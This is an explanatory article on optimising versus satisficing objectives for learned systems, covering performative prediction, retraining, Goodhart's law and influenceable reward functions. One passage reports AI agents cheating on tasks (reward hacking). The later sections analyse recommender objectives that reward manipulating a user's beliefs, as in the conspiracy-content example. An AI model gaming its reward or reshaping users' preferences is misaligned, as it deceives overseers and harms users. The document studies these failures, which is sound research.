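# Satisficing and optimising as objectives for learned systems in changing environments

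## Objectives, baselines and environments that respond

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Its designers pick a measurable quantity, the objective, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make that quantity as high as possible, or as low as possible if it measures error. This is optimising, or maximising, which means choosing the option with the best expected value of the objective. A less demanding goal is to satisfice, which means accepting an option because it reaches a set threshold, whether or not a better one exists. The term comes from Herbert Simon's work on how people decide in complex environments. Another less demanding goal is to improve on a baseline, such as whatever the organisation does now.

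The choice between satisficing and optimising matters partly because a learned system can affect the people whose behaviour it learned from. A credit score changes what borrowers pay, a traffic forecast changes where people drive, and a recommendation changes what people watch. The option that looked best before release may therefore not be the best one afterwards.

### One system, from training to retraining

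On TikTok or YouTube Shorts, the next clip starts by itself, so clicks are a poor guide to what viewers like, as *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out. Short-video services instead predict watch time, which is how many seconds a given viewer will spend on a given clip.

The model is the part of the system that makes the prediction. It takes in features of the viewer and the clip (past viewing, topic, time of day) and returns a number of seconds. Its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers usually written θ, determine which features lead to which prediction. A loss scores each prediction against what the viewer then did. With absolute error as the loss, predicting 50 seconds for a clip that the viewer watched for 36 costs 14. Training is the search for parameters that keep the average loss low on past viewings, in the hope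 of a low risk, meaning a low expected loss on data z from some distribution D:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe in *Performative Prediction* that the usual theory treats the data distribution D as fixed, whatever model the service runs. This assumption fails for a recommender, because D changes with the model.

A prediction has no effect until someone acts on it. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, which here means choosing the next clip to play. The obvious policy plays the clip with the highest predicted watch time, but the same model could also be used with a policy that picks at random among all clips with a predicted watch time above 30 seconds.

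A model with smaller prediction errors can still lead to worse choices. Suppose a viewer would watch clip A for 36 seconds and clip B for 34. A model that predicts 50 and 20 is off by 14 seconds on each, but the service still plays A, the better clip. If the model instead predicts 34 and 36, it is off by only 2 seconds on each, but the service plays B. For this reason, the 2026 paper puts a consistent ranking ahead of accurate numbers. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025), which covers a model running on a live service, reports both the average absolute error and a score for how well the predicted order matches the true one.

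Some systems learn the policy directly. In reinforcement learning, the system takes an action, receives a number called a reward (such as seconds watched) and adjusts its policy to increase total reward. A reward plays the same role as a loss, except that the system maximises it instead of minimising it.

The service deploys a model when it starts using it for real viewers. Often it runs an A/B test, in which some viewers get the new model while the rest keep the old one, and engineers compare the two groups on watch time, views and other counts. Once deployed, the model affects the data engineers later use to retrain it, because the service records how long people watched the clips it played but has no such data for the clips it passed over. Many of the newer records used in retraining exist only because an earlier version of the model promoted the clips they describe. *When Predictions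 Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes the same effect in lending, where a bank that approves loans with a model later has repayment data only for the loans it approved.

### Drift and performativity

Some change in an environment, called drift, would happen with or without the model. For example, viewers' tastes evolve over the years, as YouTube reminds creators on its help pages. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital whose patients grow older as the population ages.

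Performativity is the effect of a deployed model on the outcomes or data it predicts. For example, hospital software that sorts patients by urgency may change who turns up and when. Creators on a video platform respond too. By the time YouTube (2012) explained why its search and suggestions now favoured watch time over views, some creators had shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers finished, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. Both groups were acting on what they believed about the ranking. YouTube told them that these tactics might not work, because it was ranking videos by their contribution to a longer viewing session.

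Telling drift from performativity requires knowing what the data would have looked like if the service had never deployed the model, and this can seldom be determined from records alone. Watch time on cooking clips may rise because more people have taken up cooking or because the service has started to promote those clips, and the log looks the same either way. An A/B test helps measure the model's effect on viewers, but is less useful for measuring its effect on creators, who upload the same video for both groups.

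Usage of "drift" varies. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the research area of that name, uses "concept drift" for shifts from any source, and Fybish and Susnjak count "performative drift" as one kind of concept drift. Keeping "drift" for change that the model did not cause makes it easier to distinguish from change that the model did cause.

Many learned systems do not change what they predict or classify. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, give the examples of protein structure prediction and astronomical classification, where labelling a galaxy does not change it.

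### Predictions that come true and predictions that undo themselves

A performative prediction can be self-fulfilling, meaning that it helps bring about the outcome it forecasts. In the standard example, from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default and charges a high interest rate to cover it. The higher payments make default more likely. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a video platform prominently displays a clip that its model predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Fybish and Susnjak describe a medical case in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model forecasts that the patient will die.

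Other predictions are self-negating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. The navigation system recommends a small country road as the fastest way home, and so many drivers take it that it jams. Self-negation can also be beneficial, as when a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well.

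These effects distort the ordinary measures of accuracy. If a readmission model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk and follow-up care halves it, about 20 come back instead of 40. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, even though it did what the hospital bought it for. The bank's records mislead in the opposite direction, because the defaults seem to confirm the high-risk label and the records don't show how many of those borrowers would have repaid at a lower rate. Sometimes an institution wants its forecast to prove wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite school districts in the United States that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate in order to help them do so.

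The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this kind of feedback made it impossible to forecast the economy using only theory and statistics. Perdomo and colleagues instead ask which models do well on the data that their own deployment produces. They distinguish a performatively stable model, which retraining on that data would leave unchanged, from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest expected loss after deployment.

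### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The designers care about something closer to whether viewers were glad they watched, but nobody can log that directly. Watch time is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for the real concern.

YouTube has changed its proxy more than once. Ranking by views rewarded thumbnails that drew clicks to disappointing videos, so the company introduced watch time in 2012 and, by its own account, accepted an immediate 20% fall in views. But watch time also counted late-night viewing that people regretted. YouTube now surveys viewers and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five stars. Not everyone fills in a survey on every video, so a model predicts the missing answers, which makes the newer proxy partly a prediction. The company holds back some real responses to check the model.

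Goodhart's law is the general warning about proxies. Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later; Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its spread to Marilyn Strathern. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which are easy to picture on a video service:

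- Regressional: the clips with the highest watch time include some where the viewer had simply left the phone running, so selecting for the score also selects for noise.
- Extremal: a link between minutes and enjoyment that held for ordinary clips may not hold for an eight-hour loop.
- Causal: the service removes the pause between clips, which adds minutes without adding enjoyment.
- Adversarial: creators pad their videos.

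In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the decision-maker accepts every state whose proxy score reaches a cut-off. Setting a threshold on a proxy therefore doesn't automatically avoid Goodhart's law, though the selection pressure grows as the cut-off rises.

How much damage optimising a proxy does depends on how its error is distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy, and examine the expected goal among cases with M above a cut-off m, as m grows. In the case they call benign, G and ξ are independent and both follow bell curves. If the goal has three times the variance of the discrepancy, each extra unit of cut-off eventually raises the expected goal by about three quarters of a unit. In their other case, very large discrepancies are much more common than under a bell curve and tend to occur where the goal is low. The expected goal shrinks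 towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b describes how quickly large discrepancies become rare. With b = 3, doubling the cut-off leaves a quarter of the expected goal. Designers can rarely tell in advance which case they are in, because they do not observe G and ξ separately.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the proxy but does badly on what its designers wanted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures this in AI agents as the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. A November 2026 report put the figure at 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

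Goodhart's law and performativity overlap but are distinct. Padding a video to raise its ranking involves both. The jammed country road involves performativity but, as Kehrenberg and colleagues stress, no gaming of a measure. The phone left running gives the service misleading data even if nobody has reacted to the model.

### Three targets

| Target | What someone must know | When it counts as met |
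|---|---|---|
| The maximum | How every available option would score, including any change its own deployment causes | No available option has a higher expected score |
| A threshold | The fixed level, and how the chosen option scores | The option reaches the level, whether or not a better one exists |
| Improvement over a baseline | How the option and the baseline score under the same conditions | The option beats the baseline, by an agreed margin if there is one |

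One company can use a maximising objective, a threshold and a baseline. YouTube's help pages list "Maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" as a goal of its recommendation system. Its account of how recommendations work also sets a threshold: recommendation-driven views of "borderline" content (material that comes close to breaking its rules) should stay below 0.5% of all views. An A/B test against the existing model compares a new model with a baseline.

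The last two targets often share the name "satisficing". De Unánue and Sobrino cite Simon for the idea of a solution that is good enough relative to one's aspirations, but then ask that a model be better than what the organisation is doing now, which is a different requirement. Suppose the current recommender yields 20 valued minutes per visit, two candidates would yield 21 and 24, and the threshold is 22. Both candidates beat the baseline, but only the second reaches the threshold. If a rival service then launches and people have less time to spare, the current system might yield 15 and the candidates 16 and 18. Both would still beat the baseline, but neither would reach the threshold. Had the threshold been 18 from the start, the current system would have met it before the rival arrived and would not have needed replacing. The two requirements coincide only if the threshold is set at the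 baseline's score, a tie counts as a pass, and the baseline's score then stays the same.

### Where the question has come up

De Unánue and Sobrino draw on fifteen years of work with governments, applying machine learning to public policy, to argue that the optimum moves as one seeks it and that the comparison that matters is with current practice. Research on performative prediction mostly keeps low loss as the aim and examines what it should mean once the model influences the data. In operations research, the applied mathematics of planning and allocation, analysts also choose whether to maximise a quantity such as profit or require it to reach a target. In AI safety, the concern is the strength of the optimisation itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit on it in general-purpose AI, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that a proxy can look sound under weak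 optimisation and then fail under strong optimisation with little or no warning.

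## What counts as optimal when deployment changes the data

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, responded to Morgenstern's doubts about public economic forecasts by asking whether a published forecast could still come true after people had reacted to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a graph of a candidate's actual vote share against the forecast share, both between 0 and 1. If the actual share changes continuously with the forecast, the curve runs from the left edge of the square to the right edge without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and result are equal. A pollster who publishes the forecast at that point will be right.

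The argument leaves open whether the number is a good one to publish, and there may be several such numbers. A learned model also makes many predictions at once from limited information and usually can't get them all right. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a model still fits the data after its release and whether another model would have ended up with a lower loss.

### Performative risk

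Perdomo and colleagues start from a function D(θ), the distribution map, which gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Writing "argmin" for the value of θ that makes an expression smallest, the performatively optimal and performatively stable models are

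θ_PO = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ)) and

θ_PS = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data in the formula for the optimal model, but only the predictions in the formula for the stable model.

Engineers can check whether a deployed model is stable by fitting the best model to data already collected under the deployed one and seeing whether it does any better on those data. They can't check optimality this way, because data collected under one model don't show what would have happened under another. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that both definitions assume the environment has no memory, meaning that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it.

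### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each flip comes with a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and squared error is the loss. The true probability of heads is

1/2 + μX + εθX,

where μ is the feature's own effect and ε is the effect of the forecast. With a positive ε, the forecast is partly self-fulfilling.

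Let μ and ε both be 0.2. The performative risk of model θ is then 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ². Three models are worth comparing, including one fitted to flips from before any forecast could affect them.

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True rate when X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
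| Performatively optimal | 1/3 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

Repeated retraining leads to the stable model, θ = 0.25. The best fit to data produced by model θ is 0.2 + 0.2θ, so a team that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248. Each retraining closes four fifths of the remaining gap.

The optimal model has a lower expected error than the stable model because it is overconfident. The expected squared error of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared gap between the forecast and the true rate p, plus the unpredictability of the outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. The stable model has no gap and an unpredictability of 0.1875. The optimal model has a squared gap of 0.0044, but it moves the coin's true rate further from 50%, which reduces the unpredictability to 0.1789 and the total error to 0.1833.

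Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes to a low loss learning, which means fitting the data at hand, and steering, which means moving the data to where the loss is lower. A test on existing data measures only learning. While the stable model is in use, the optimal model scores 0.194 on the current flips against the stable model's 0.1875, so a team relying on an ordinary comparison would reject it. If the team deployed it anyway and then retrained, the best fit to the new data would be θ = 0.267, with an expected loss of 0.179 on that data. Once deployed, that model would have a risk of 0.186, which is worse than the optimal model's, and further retraining would lead back to θ = 0.25.

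### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in θ at no less than some fixed rate, like a bowl. It must be smooth, so that a small change in the data changes its slope only slightly. And the response must be limited in its sensitivity, so that a small change in the model moves the data only a little. (They measure the movement by how much probability has to travel and how far.) The three combine into one number:

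ρ = sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

Without these conditions, retraining can fail even when a good model exists. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which outcomes are normally distributed around εθ and the loss is squared error. The best fit to data from model θ is then εθ. If ε is 2, a team that starts at 1 moves to 2, 4 and 8, even though the performative risk is convex with its minimum at 0. Retraining can also fail when the loss has too little curvature. Perdomo and colleagues construct a loss that is linear in θ, for which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 however weak the feedback.

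Their other counterexample involves a sudden jump in the response. To illustrate, suppose a hospital nurse visits every patient whose forecast risk of readmission is 50% or more, a visit always prevents readmission, and every patient without a visit comes back. If the model forecasts 0, the patient returns, so retraining raises the forecast to 1. The nurse then visits and the patient stays well, so retraining lowers the forecast to 0 again. The forecasts alternate for ever, each with the maximum loss of 1. No stable model exists, but the optimal model forecasts exactly 50%, which triggers a visit and gives a loss of 0.25.

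This is an artificial case, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, avoid the problem by letting the institution choose between several models at random. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produces. The hospital could forecast 50% for half its patients and 49% for the rest. Half the patients would then return, the average loss would be about 0.255, and no single forecast could have scored below 0.25 on those data. The mixture is therefore close to optimal as a forecast but much worse as medicine, since forecasting 50% for everyone would have prevented every readmission.

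Farina and Perdomo prove that a nearly stable mixture always exists when the loss is convex, however the data respond to deployment. Their procedure finds one in roughly d × log(1/tolerance) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. They point out that the number of deployments matters because a large platform may collect data every day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. If ρ is at most 1, engineers can also average the mixture's parameters to get a single stable model. The guarantee is more useful for small models than for large neural networks, because the number of deployments grows with d and the loss must be convex.

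Finding a stable model is harder when the feedback is strong. If the response has no jumps, the parameters lie in a bounded range and the loss is convex, Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model exists for any ρ. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding one to high precision can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, a problem widely thought to have no efficient algorithm. This holds even for squared error and a linear response.

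### How far apart stable and optimal models can lie

In the coin example, the stable and optimal models differ by 0.083 in θ and by about 2% in risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general bound, which is that the distance between them is at most

2 × (how fast the loss can change with the data) × sensitivity ÷ curvature.

If deployment barely changes the data, retraining therefore comes close to the optimum. Miller and colleagues show that the bound can be too loose to be informative. In one of their examples, deploying θ moves the outcome z to εθ. Suppose ε is 0.75 and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Then ρ is 0.75, so retraining converges, in this case to 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining has found the worst available model. If θ can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the best models are at the two ends, with a risk of −25 compared with 0 for the retrained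 model. A wide enough range makes this gap as large as one likes.

In this example the trouble starts when ρ passes one half. Miller and colleagues show that below that value the performative risk is convex for a broad class of responses, so a search that keeps moving downhill ends at the optimum. The class consists of responses for which the loss on data from an average of two models is no higher than the average of the losses on the two models' own data. Even when the risk is convex, retraining can still miss the optimum. In the coin example, the feedback is weak and the risk is convex, but retraining stops at 0.25.

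To reach the optimum, engineers have to learn how the data respond to deployment. Miller and colleagues propose first deploying a range of randomly chosen models to estimate that response, then minimising the loss against the estimate. In a simulated credit-scoring task where applicants adjust their features to get a better score, this two-stage method reached significantly higher accuracy than retraining, even with very weak feedback. It needed a few thousand samples, whereas a generic trial-and-error search had not fully converged after a million. In a real bank, however, the first stage would mean scoring applicants with models that nobody expected to be good.

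### Strong feedback and stable signals

For a recommender, a ρ below 1 may be too much to hope for, since what a service displays has a large effect on what people watch. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, replaces the assumption of weak feedback with a different one, that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In the watch-time example, the average watch time of clip X after the service deploys model h is

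αf*(X) + βh(X).

The stable signal f* might be the quality of the clip, α is its strength, and β is the strength of the feedback. Training minimises squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction, which pulls predictions towards zero. Each round of retraining then gives

f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t) / (1 + δ).

This converges to αf* / (1 + δ − β) if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Otherwise, it converges only if the team starts at the fixed point.

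Suppose β is 1.5, so that each extra second of predicted watch time leads to a second and a half of real watch time, because the service shows the clip more prominently. Suppose also that αf* is 10 seconds for a good clip and 4 seconds for a weaker one. Starting from predictions of zero:

| Predicted seconds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good clip, δ = 0 | 10 | 25 | 47.5 | Grows without limit |
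| Weaker clip, δ = 0 | 4 | 10 | 19 | Grows without limit |
| Good clip, δ = 1 | 5 | 8.75 | 11.6 | 20 |
| Weaker clip, δ = 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 8 |

Without the penalty, there is still a stable model, but it predicts −20 seconds for the good clip and −8 for the weaker one, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.5. With the penalty, each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 0.75.

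The limit preserves the order of the clips but not the absolute numbers, which is also Hardt's conclusion. The service predicts 20 seconds for the good clip, but viewers watch for 40. A model that predicted zero for both clips would have a lower squared error, missing by 10 and 4 seconds instead of 20 and 8, but it would be useless for choosing between them. This is the same conflict between accuracy and ranking as in the first section, where a more accurate model chose the worse clip, except that here the data respond to the predictions.

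Engineers can also recover the missing numbers from two rounds of retraining if nothing else changes in the meantime. With δ = 1, the good clip's prediction rises by 5 seconds in the first round and 3.75 in the second. The ratio of the second rise to the first is 0.75. Multiplying it by 1 + δ gives β = 1.5, which can then be used to calculate the 10 seconds of stable signal.

Hardt suggests that if clicks are 90% display position and 10% quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. That depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt also derives the limit for feedback that varies, and in that case the ranking can reverse. If β is 0.5 for the good clip and 1.5 for the weaker one, with δ still at 1, the predictions settle at 6.7 seconds for the good clip and 8 seconds for the weaker one. This could happen on a service that promotes some kinds of clip more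 aggressively than others. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that raising a penalty to force convergence can remove the meaningful equilibria.

### What minimising performative risk does to the population

The optimal coin model did better by making the coin more predictable. In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) work out the effects of this incentive when the predictions are about a group of people. They compare a provider that minimises performative risk with a naive one that forecasts the rate it last observed.

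One of their cases is a company that forecasts how often its drug works, where a placebo effect makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling. In their model, the new cure rate is a weighted average of the forecast and the rate that would have held anyway, with weight α on the forecast. If that underlying rate is 70% and α is 0.2, the naive company forecasts 70% and is right. To minimise performative risk, the company should instead forecast 76.7%, and the true rate becomes 71.3%. If α is 0.4, it should forecast 100%, and the true rate becomes 82%.

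More patients recover, but Tsoy and colleagues note that exaggerated forecasts could make it harder to find the most effective drug. The incentive can also push forecasts too low. If a drug cures 30% of patients and α is 0.2, the same formula gives a forecast of 23.3%, and the cure rate falls to 28.7%. The loss is lower when outcomes are more certain, whether patients are certain to recover or certain not to.

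When forecasts are self-negating, minimising performative risk can make them more accurate and less disruptive than naive forecasts. Suppose road A would be the less busy of two roads 70% of the time, and α is −0.2. A naive forecast of 70% sends enough drivers to road A that it is less busy only 62% of the time. The forecast that minimises performative risk is 61.4%, and the outcome is 63.7%. But if the provider updates its forecasts faster than drivers can react, and the feedback is strong, minimising performative risk over the long run makes traffic swing back and forth between the roads.

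These results cover yes-or-no outcomes and linear responses, and the formulas assume that the provider knows the response. Tsoy and colleagues expect the preference for predictable outcomes to hold more widely, because the split into error and unpredictability applies to many other kinds of data.

### Whether an optimum exists

An environment that responds to predictions can still have an optimum, even if, as De Unánue and Sobrino argue, the optimum moves as one seeks it. The coin responds to every forecast, and its optimum is exactly 1/3. More generally, a minimum of the performative risk must exist whenever the risk varies continuously with the parameters and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded range. People who say there is no optimum may have any of five different problems in mind.

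Sometimes the optimum is undefined. In Miller and colleagues' example, where retraining found the worst model, the risk falls for ever if θ has no limits. Engineers can impose a limit, but the best model is then at that limit, so an arbitrary choice determines which model is best. If a bank's earlier models still affect today's borrowers, a new model's loss depends on those models and on how long the new one stays in use. The optimum is then also undefined until someone fixes a starting point and a time horizon. Tsoy and colleagues do this by adding up losses over time and giving later ones less weight.

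More often, the optimum is defined but unknown. If engineers know only that the coin's ε lies between 0.1 and 0.25, its optimum could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.4, and no number of flips made before the first forecast can narrow this down. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves a general result of this kind, in which the remaining error is proportional to the uncertainty about the response. Experiments help, but they change the population the engineers are trying to learn about. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this trade-off with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. The more job seekers an agency assigns to training because of its predictions, the weaker the guarantee that a model developed on a sample will work for the whole population.

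An optimum can also be unstable under ordinary retraining. In the coin example, retraining moves the model away from the optimum as soon as new data arrive, and in the hospital example it never reaches the optimum. An optimum exists in both cases, and the problem is the retraining procedure. The remedy is to stop retraining or to account for how deployment changes the data when retraining.

With drift, an optimum exists at every moment, but it moves. If the feature's own effect on the coin, μ, drifts from 0.2 to 0.26, the optimum moves from 0.33 to 0.43, a larger change than the drift itself because of feedback. Hardt shows that if the feedback stays below 1 + δ throughout, retraining still gradually erases the effect of the starting model. If the environment settles, so do the predictions, and if it follows a regular cycle, the predictions eventually do too. Under arbitrary drift there may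 be no single stable model, and two rounds of retraining are no longer enough to measure the strength of the feedback.

An optimum can be well defined, known and stable, and still be undesirable. Miller and colleagues describe a case where the average outcome always equals the prediction and the spread of outcomes grows in proportion to it. If watch time behaved like this, every model would be stable, since each would be right on average. The optimal model would predict zero watch time because that would eliminate the spread, and users would then watch nothing.

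Designers can try to prevent this by adding a term for what they want to the objective. Miller and colleagues suggest that a bank could add a penalty that grows as the default rate moves away from a target, and a designer might want a similar penalty for a system that affects people's preferences. But retraining holds the current data fixed, and the penalty depends only on the data, so it adds the same amount to every candidate model's loss. A bank that only retrains would end up with the same model with or without the penalty.

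## Maximising approval when the system changes the people who judge it

When the objective is people's approval, deploying a system can change the standard of success as well as the outcomes, because the system influences the people who judge it. A recommender that maximises enjoyment can show people what they already like, or it can change their tastes to fit what it shows. A bank's model, by contrast, may change how many borrowers default, but it doesn't change what counts as a default.

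Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal model of this problem. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over a number of steps H, called the horizon. Their dynamic-reward version adds Θ, the set of cognitive states the person might be in:

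M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. In the earlier formulas it stood for the model's parameters. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s while the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober person, for example, can have views about how a bartender should treat them once they are drunk.

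A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores these actions differently depending on which state he is in.

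| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designers maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. The first piece of conspiracy content scores −100, because natural Bob is judging it, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, constant influence yields 100H − 200, while doing nothing yields 10H. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 against 0), but influence is better over three (100 against 30). Over any horizon longer than two steps, the optimal policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have much the same objective, since they add up clicks and other engagement as these occur.

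Adding the scores together assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale. Without that assumption, a higher total can't support the possible defence that Bob ends up more satisfied by his own standards. In another of the paper's examples, the original person gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the influenced person gives them 25 and 20. Both would rather the system left them alone. A system that maximises the running total still influences the person at every step except the last, because the influenced version gives higher scores to everything. Over ten steps, it collects 185 points, compared with 50 if it never influenced the person.

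### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts at each step. The third column shows the policy each objective produces for Bob over a long horizon.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Policy for Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Influence him | Rewards turning people into more generous judges |
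| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Depends on how he starts | Can lock in the initial preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences evolve | Leave him alone | Often permits little except inaction |
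| Myopic reward | The person at that step, ignoring all later steps | Depends on his current state | Still favours influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Depends on the version chosen | Designers must choose, and the policy can still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version, each comparing the policy with inaction | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

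Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback. People rate a response after reading it, so a response can earn a high rating by persuading them that it is good. In Bob's case, this objective favours influence even over a single step, because Bob gives it 100 once he has been influenced.

Judging every outcome by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if the designers measure his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the optimal policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he loses interest by chance, the system will try to restore that interest, regardless of what he now wants. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy content. The policy then resembles a performatively stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged.

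A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also lead the person away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. The system encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his former self would have wanted it to.

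### Shorter and longer horizons

A system that maximises real-time reward does not influence Bob when its horizon is one or two steps, so shortening the horizon removes the incentive to influence him. It can also make influence impossible if changing someone's mind takes more steps than the system considers.

Clickbait, by contrast, gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that maximises only the immediate reward will recommend it, while one with a longer horizon takes the later loss into account. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough to reward making users addicted.

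They also prove a theorem about a simple case in which a person has two possible versions, nothing is random, and the change from one version to the other can't be reversed. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best available without it, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

It can be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube chose one video at a time according to the watch time it predicted for the whole session. Although each choice looks short-sighted, such a system ends up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session if engineers keep retraining it on the sessions it produces and its predictions are accurate enough. Carroll and colleagues note that real services are messier, since their environments change and they filter and rearrange the recommendations.

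### Requiring every version to agree

Most of the eight objectives either permit influence that some version of the person would object to or try to rule out influence altogether. Carroll and colleagues propose a different condition, unambiguous desirability, which permits influence if every reachable version of the person likes the policy at least as much as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

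EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π as judged by θ, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, keeps the condition and also rules out any policy if another would be better for one version and no worse for any other.

Natural Bob scores each piece of conspiracy content at −100 instead of 10, which lowers his total by 110. Influenced Bob's total rises by 200, but a policy fails if either version of Bob objects. This rules out every policy that ever shows him the content and leaves only inaction.

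The condition allows the system to do more when the present and future versions of a person agree on something. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either one to remaining undecided, and so does Taylor now. The system may therefore encourage either career.

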